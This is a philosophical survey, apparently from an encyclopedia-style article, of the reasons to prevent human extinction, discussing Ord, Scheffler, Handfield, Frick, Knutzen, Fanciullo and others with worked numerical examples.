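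In a 2020 article in *Inquiry*, R. Jay Wallace argues that the humanity we love is a biological species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings over its history. He is wary of altering human nature too far, because our limitations are part of what gives athletic, artistic and scientific achievements their value. He says that love of humanity in this sense gives us reasons to be concerned about future generations, but not reasons to care directly about individual future people. In a footnote he raises the possibility that conditions meeting everyone's basic needs might be bad for culture, in which case love of humanity and concern for people would conflict. *On the love for humanity and future generations* (2025) defends a more direct concern, arguing from our reactions to different possible futures that we do love humanity and so care about later generations too.

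Finneron-Burns tests what we mean by "humanity" with cases in which human beings survive but something else is lost:

- A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can never rebuild the population.
- A virus removes everyone's ability to reason, so there is no more art, science or complex language.
- Everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.

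She thinks humanity has ended in all three cases. This might suggest that only our abilities and achievements matter, and some philosophers hold a similar view. Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Ord would include any new moral agents we bring into existence. But on these definitions, uploaded human minds or conscious artificial intelligence could carry humanity on without any human beings. Finneron-Burns cites Derek Shiller, who argues that if artificial minds would have much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them.

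To avoid this conclusion, she defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She draws on Bernard Williams's idea that something can matter to us even if it makes no difference from a cosmic point of view. On her account, being replaced by intelligent machines would be no better than leaving no successor.

That seems too strict. Attachment comes in degrees, so a person could regret the loss of human beings and still be glad that something remembered their music, which is roughly Scheffler's position. Calling humanity extinct when billions of people are living under a cruel government is also odd. They might overthrow it, and we would have a reason to help them. It seems better to say that humanity has survived in a terrible condition, and that the people who love it want more for it than survival.

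### How far ahead do the reasons reach?

Scheffler wants the chain of generations to continue into the indefinite future, but some of his reasons may not apply that far ahead. Reasons of interest probably fade with distance. Handfield observes that if people gave up philosophy soon after his death, this would threaten his own projects much more than Plato's, which have already lasted a long time. Reasons of valuation also weaken as the languages and traditions we know disappear. Love of humanity need not fade in the same way, since a parent can care how a child will fare long after the parent has died. But it may be hard to extend that love to humanity a million years from now, when our descendants might be unrecognisable.

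In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) compares our dismay at the idea of extinction to that of a couple who hoped for children and find they cannot have any. He thinks a generation can have good reasons of its own to want successors. From an impersonal standpoint, however, he sees no obvious difference between an earlier and a later end, because some generation has to be the last. He also denies that humanity would die young if it vanished tomorrow, because whether today is its childhood or its old age depends on how much longer it lasts.

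Handfield puts this into a simple model. If there are *n* generations in all, the well-being of generation *i* is

*wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)*

where *pᵢ* stands for goods the generation produces and enjoys itself, and *sᵢ(n)* for goods it gets from later generations that carry on its projects. To see how this works, suppose that every generation has 60 units of its own and gains another 20 from each of the next two generations, if they exist.

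| Generation | Well-being if history ends after generation 5 | Well-being if history ends after generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100 each | 100 each |
| 4 | 80 | 100 |
| 5 | 60 | 80 |
| 6 | never exists | 60 |

In both histories the last two generations miss out on a total of 60 units, so the loss is only postponed, as Lenman points out. But generations 4 and 5 are better off if generation 6 exists, and generation 6 can't complain of being made worse off, because otherwise it would not have existed. Generations near the end always have this kind of reason to postpone extinction. Handfield considers it the most powerful reason we have to prolong the species, and it is mainly the last generations who have it.

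It would therefore apply to us in full if extinction threatened this century, since we would be among the last. But the first three generations in the table would gain nothing from a sixth, and by the same reasoning we have almost no stake in whether humanity lasts one million years or two. Parfit thought losing those later ages would be most of the disaster.

In the same model, these reasons could lead us to do something terrible. Suppose generation 6 would be so miserable that its own goods came to −50. Generations 4 and 5 would still gain 20 each from its existence, so they would have a reason to create people whose lives were not worth living. Handfield thinks this conflict will almost certainly arise if our species lasts long enough. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable long before engulfing it in around five billion years, and even if our descendants settle elsewhere, the universe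 will eventually run out of usable energy.

He does not think climate change or nuclear war would bring us to that point, because there is a fair chance later generations would flourish and make up for a bad period. Someone who holds the procreation asymmetry cannot count that later happiness as making up for the suffering. For such a person the conflict may already have begun, and love of humanity would have to outweigh whatever suffering lies ahead.

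## Do our past, our character or humanity's own worth give us reasons to survive?

Attachment-based reasons don't apply to people who feel no attachment to humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord offers reasons meant to appeal to almost anyone. The book is about existential risks, which Ord defines as threats to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, but so would an irreversible collapse of civilization or a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime.

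### Ord's five grounds

Ord first considers the people alive now. If a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic killed everyone this century, about seven billion people would die early, many of them from hunger, burns or disease. We don't need a moral theory to see why that would be terrible. Ord grants that humanity could in principle end painlessly if everyone decided not to have children, but the risks he studies are nothing like that.

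Ord cares more about the loss of the future. He denies that people matter less because they live later, just as he would worry equally about his wife whether she fell ill in Kenya or at home in Oxford. If we discounted well-being by a fixed percentage every year, curing one person's headache a million years from now would count for more than saving a billion people from agony a million years after that.

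Like Greaves's claim that future people matter, this argument does not show that we have a reason to make sure they exist. Ord finds the theories that deny such a reason implausible. He also replies that almost anything that threatens to kill everyone also threatens to leave a few survivors in a ruined world, and that on all but the least plausible of these theories we ought to protect the survivors' descendants. So a person who accepts the intuition of neutrality can support most of the policies Ord wants. But this reply does not apply to Glover's drug, which would leave no descendants to protect.

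Ord's other reasons to avoid extinction are what earlier generations did for us, the virtues and vices of humanity as a whole, and the chance that we are alone in the universe.

| Ground | Does it assume that adding happy lives makes the world better? | Does it count against Glover's drug? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people now alive | No | No |
| Loss of the future | Yes, unless the loss is one of achievements | Yes |
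| Obligations to the past | No | Yes |
| Humanity's character | No | Only if survival is valuable for some other reason |
| Cosmic significance | No | Yes, if nobody else is out there |

In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast on *The Precipice* (2020), Ord described the obligations to the past as "deontological", or matters of duty. These obligations and the appeal to character are the clearest non-consequentialist reasons on his list. The appeal to cosmic significance is mostly a claim about what would make the universe better or worse, though not about the sum of happiness.

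Ord also explained in the interview why he gives so many reasons. He said that calculations like Bostrom's had always felt to him like a proof that zero equals one, where you can't find the faulty step but still don't believe the conclusion, and that people from the humanities often found them alarming. He wanted to show that people with quite different principles could reach the same conclusion, and that any one of his arguments would be enough. He is most confident of the reasons based on the present and the future.

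Jim Holt, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, still found the case incomplete, because Ord does not fully explain why humanity's disappearance should matter to those of us alive now. Holt also worried about how much we would have to sacrifice. If each century of civilization has a value *V* and humanity has a constant chance *r* of not surviving the century, the expected value of the whole future is about *V/r*. With a risk of one in six, this is 6*V*. Halving the risk raises it to 12*V*, and halving it again raises it to 24*V*, so the second halving is worth twice as much as the first. The safer humanity already is, the more we gain by halving the risk again. This problem arises for anyone who adds up the value of all future centuries, but a debt to the dead does not grow in this way.

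### Debts to the dead

About a hundred billion people lived before us, and we owe them almost everything we have. Ord borrows Edmund Burke's idea that society is a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. When his daughter was born, Ord realised how much his parents had done for him and apologised that he could never do as much for them. They told him that children pass such help on to the next generation rather than return it. Ord suggests that our duties to future people may come from what earlier people did for us.

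But passing something on requires someone to receive it. A couple who choose not to have children do not wrong their parents, however much those parents gave up. Ord needs to explain why a whole generation that made the same choice would wrong its ancestors.

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Kaczmarek and Beard consider a case in which everyone alive agrees to let humanity die out, so that no living person has a complaint. They argue that we would still wrong the people who made grave sacrifices for posterity, because those sacrifices are worthwhile only if later generations exist and have lives worth living. Ending the species would make the sacrifices less worthwhile.

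Most of us think it wrong to break a deathbed promise even if nobody will find out. This counts against the obvious objection that the dead can't be wronged because nothing can hurt them any more. Suppose a woman spends her savings planting an orchard for her village and dies before it bears fruit, and her neighbours then burn it down for fun. They make her work a failure, though they cause her no pain. If that wrongs her, Kaczmarek and Beard's argument doesn't require the dead to suffer.

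It is harder to say what past people made their sacrifices for. A soldier who died so that his grandchildren could live in freedom got what he wanted if they did, and extinction now would not change that. Finneron-Burns raised this difficulty in a 2022 reply, arguing that Kaczmarek and Beard are unclear about what it takes to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also objected that they assume, without support, that existence can be a benefit. The woman's neighbours defeat her purpose in planting the orchard by having no children only if she wanted there to be villagers, not if she planted it for whoever might live in the village.

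Some people in the past did care about the distant future. Ord quotes Seneca, who wrote around the year 65 that it would take many ages to understand the heavens, and looked forward to discoveries by people who would have forgotten him. But even a sacrifice made for the distant future can't by itself oblige us to continue the project it was made for. People have also given their lives for empires and religions that they hoped would last forever, and we do nothing wrong by letting those end. So what we owe people like Seneca depends partly on whether their project deserves to continue.

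Ord adds that if we died out now, we could never make up for humanity's past wrongs, such as genocide and the destruction of ecosystems. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, accepts that we have reasons to make amends if humanity continues, but does not think these are reasons to continue. This resembles the logic of Frick's promise analogy. Ord's point has some force where the victims are still around, since a last generation might need more time to compensate them or to clean up its waste for the sake of other animals. But that would justify delaying extinction by a few centuries at most.

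### Unfinished business

Knutzen is sceptical of duties to the dead in general, but he thinks history matters in another way. He takes up a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who rejected the idea that we should create people for the sake of their happiness. Bennett still thought it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because it has been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours are unfinished.

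Knutzen argues that extinction would be bad partly because it would stop us from completing valuable projects that have a goal, or from getting closer to completing them. Science is one such project, because scientists are trying to understand nature and can get closer to doing so. Artists have no comparable goal, so we can want art to continue, but it makes little sense to want it finished. Scheffler's reasons of valuation, by contrast, would be satisfied if people went on singing the same songs for ever.

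The goal has to be worth reaching. A climber has no reason to finish a pointless climb just because she has started it. Knutzen also limits the relevant goals to what he calls nonmoral goods, such as knowledge and beauty. Feeding everyone may be far more urgent than finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere. But we have a reason to feed people only if there are people, so feeding them isn't itself a reason for humanity to survive, while finding out about life elsewhere could be.

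Knutzen argues that this concern is distinct from concern for well-being. He compares two futures in which people are equally well off on average. In one, humanity lasts longer and total well-being is higher, but culture stagnates. In the other, humanity ends sooner, after reaching its full cultural potential. He finds the shorter future more meaningful and thinks a person could reasonably choose it.

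A critic might ask why progress matters if nobody is better off for it. Knutzen considers a chain of people holding lights, forming a beautiful pattern visible only from space, where no one is looking. He agrees that this would be pointless, but answers that people care about science, take part in it and find meaning in it. The answer is fair, but it moves his view closer to the reasons of attachment he wants to separate it from.

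The reason Knutzen describes also has a limit. It would no longer apply if our descendants finished everything worth finishing, and it would never have applied if human beings had not taken on such projects. He accepts both results because he is describing only one of the bad things about extinction. The limit is also an advantage for anyone who doubts that we should increase the number of happy people, because a small population could complete the work as well as a large one, though more slowly.

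### Can humanity be imprudent?

Ord compares humanity to an adolescent, strong enough to get into serious trouble but not yet wise enough to avoid it. A typical species lasts about a million years, and ours is about 200,000 years old. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that politicians who look two election cycles ahead are like a teenager who thinks only about the next eight hours. He says humanity lacks prudence when it ignores risks to its whole future, and lacks patience when it greatly favours the present generation. He calls such traits civilizational virtues and vices, and leaves open whether they matter morally in themselves or only help to diagnose what is going wrong.

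Philosophers disagree about whether a group can have virtues that its members lack. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, argues that even a civilization can. He discusses Miranda Fricker's account, on which a group has a virtue if its members commit themselves, as members, to a good end because it is good, and reliably achieve it. A hospital could meet this standard, but a market could not, because traders may make everyone richer without any of them aiming to. On a looser account, a group has a virtue if it steadily behaves in the right way, whatever its members intend, so even a market could qualify.

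Humanity today looks more like the market. Sandberg notes that nobody really wants climate change and no individual can cause it. He concedes that the world may not yet be coordinated enough to count as one civilization, but thinks it could become one. So it may be too early to call humanity imprudent on Fricker's account. We can already do so on the looser account, but the word then implies less blame.

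Even if humanity has a character, it is imprudent only if it puts something valuable at risk. A teenager who drives drunk is imprudent because she may ruin her own later life, but a woman who gives up chess has not been imprudent towards the games she will never play. To call Glover's last generation imprudent, we would have to show that a longer future was in humanity's interest, and Ord can't take that for granted when arguing with someone who doubts it. The same is true of impatience, which means giving later interests too little weight.

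The appeal to character works better against people who put humanity at risk without thinking about it. We can condemn a government that risks nuclear war even if no war follows and we can't agree on exactly what would have been lost. Gratitude may also be different from prudence. A generation that casually threw away everything it had inherited would seem ungrateful even if no future person had a claim to it.

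### What being alone would add

Several scientists, including Carl Sagan and Martin Rees, have suggested that our survival would have cosmic importance if there were no one else in the universe. Ord separates three possibilities. We may be the only beings who can tell right from wrong, in which case our extinction would end the only chance for moral choices to guide the universe. We may be the only ones able to understand the universe. Or Earth may be the only place with life, and we may be the only creatures able to protect that life from natural disasters and eventually spread it to other worlds.

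Rarity can matter a great deal when a thing is already valuable, as with the last copy of a good book, but it does not make a thing valuable. The arrangement of pebbles on a beach is unique, yet nobody minds when the tide changes it. On the total view, a happy human life is worth the same whether or not there are happy aliens, so our being alone in the universe matters only because no one else could use the space we would leave empty. It matters more directly to people who think it important that moral thought or scientific understanding exist *somewhere*.

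If humanity matters partly because it is the universe's only civilization, then part of the reason to prevent human extinction would disappear if astronomers found a flourishing civilization in another galaxy. That is an odd consequence, since the discovery would hardly reassure most of us. This suggests that we care about humanity for more than its uniqueness.

Protecting other species is a more practical task. Ord said in the Future of Life Institute interview that nearly all of them will die out when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, unless humans intervene. But a person who sees no reason to create happy people just to have more of them needs some reason to want more generations of happy animals. Many wild animals also have short and painful lives.

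### Final value without ever more people

Frick's proposal applies whether or not we are alone in the universe. He compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, which are valuable for their own sake. Part of appreciating such a thing properly is being disposed to make sure it survives. Humanity can survive only if new people are born. So if humanity is valuable for its own sake, we have a reason to ensure that there are future generations, and this reason does not depend on the good that life would do for the people in them.

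As with Finneron-Burns's forest, the argument does not favour a larger population, because the value belongs to humanity, not to each additional person. Someone can think that ten billion people are no better than five billion and still think it would be terrible if there were none. This fits the intuition of neutrality and explains why Parfit's last 1% matter so much. Ord mentions a similar attitude when he discusses the past. He notes that some philosophers think we should protect and cherish valuable things, and that we already treat endangered languages this way.

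Frick denies that his view would have people born for the sake of the species, whatever their lives were like. He says that humanity's value gives us a reason to want it to flourish, but not to want it to continue if it "grimly soldiers on". He adds that very bad lives could outweigh or cancel the reason.

### A miserable humanity that never ends

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that this concession creates a problem. He compares a future in which people go on being born indefinitely, all of them miserable and with no chance of improvement, with one in which the present generations live out their lives and humanity then dies out. Fanciullo thinks we should clearly choose extinction, and he expects Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard to agree, since they all want future lives to be good or at least worth living. Enough misery must therefore outweigh whatever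 value they find in humanity's survival, and Fanciullo asks how much misery that would take.

To see the difficulty, suppose there will be a million future lives, each with a well-being of either +1 or −1, and that extinction has a value of zero. If only well-being matters, survival is better than extinction when more than half the lives are good. Now suppose that humanity's survival has an additional value of 200,000.

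| Good lives | Bad lives | Total well-being | Total with humanity's additional value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 | +200,000 |
| 499,999 | 500,001 | −2 | +199,998 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | −200,000 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | −800,000 |

With this figure, survival stops being better than extinction once 600,000 of the lives are bad. Fanciullo objects that nobody could justify choosing this figure over any other. On what he calls a conditional value view, survival has additional value only while total well-being is not negative, so we don't need to choose a figure. But then the additional value would decide between survival and extinction only when total well-being was exactly zero, and he thinks a value that made so little difference would hardly be worth believing in.

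Fanciullo also considers the reply that survival and extinction can be too different to rank precisely. Neither Bach nor Einstein was the greater genius, and one more good paper by Einstein would not have made him greater than Bach. Perhaps a slightly unhappy future and extinction can't be ranked precisely either. Fanciullo answers that a sufficiently unhappy future would still be plainly worse than extinction, so the comparison must change at some point, and we have no principled way of saying where.

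The charge of arbitrariness is weaker than it may seem, because it applies to anyone who values more than one thing. We can't say exactly how many paintings a museum guard should let burn to save a visitor from a broken leg, but it doesn't follow that paintings are worthless. Fanciullo says he has not shown that these views are false, only that we should be suspicious of them when a simpler view is available. But the simpler view is the total view, which anyone who accepts the intuition of neutrality must reject.

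His criticism of conditional value also assumes that good future lives already count in favour of survival. If they don't, then of the two, only humanity's additional value favours survival, so it isn't redundant. Even if good lives do count, the additional value could affect how much people now alive should give up to prevent extinction. A better objection to a strict condition is that a single slightly unhappy life could eliminate an enormous value. Frick could avoid this by letting humanity's value decline gradually as people's lives get worse.

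But neutrality brings a different problem for those who combine it with the procreation asymmetry, since only the miserable lives then count. Suppose that humanity's survival has a fixed value of 200,000, and that each century contains billions of happy lives and a thousand miserable ones, each with a value of −1. After 200 centuries, the miserable lives will have cancelled the value of survival, and any longer future will be worse than extinction, however well most people live. A defender of final value could avoid this result by saying that each further century of survival adds value, just as it is better for a cathedral to stand for a thousand years than for five hundred. The value of each century would then have to exceed the misery in it, and Fanciullo's question about how much humanity's survival is worth would arise for every century.
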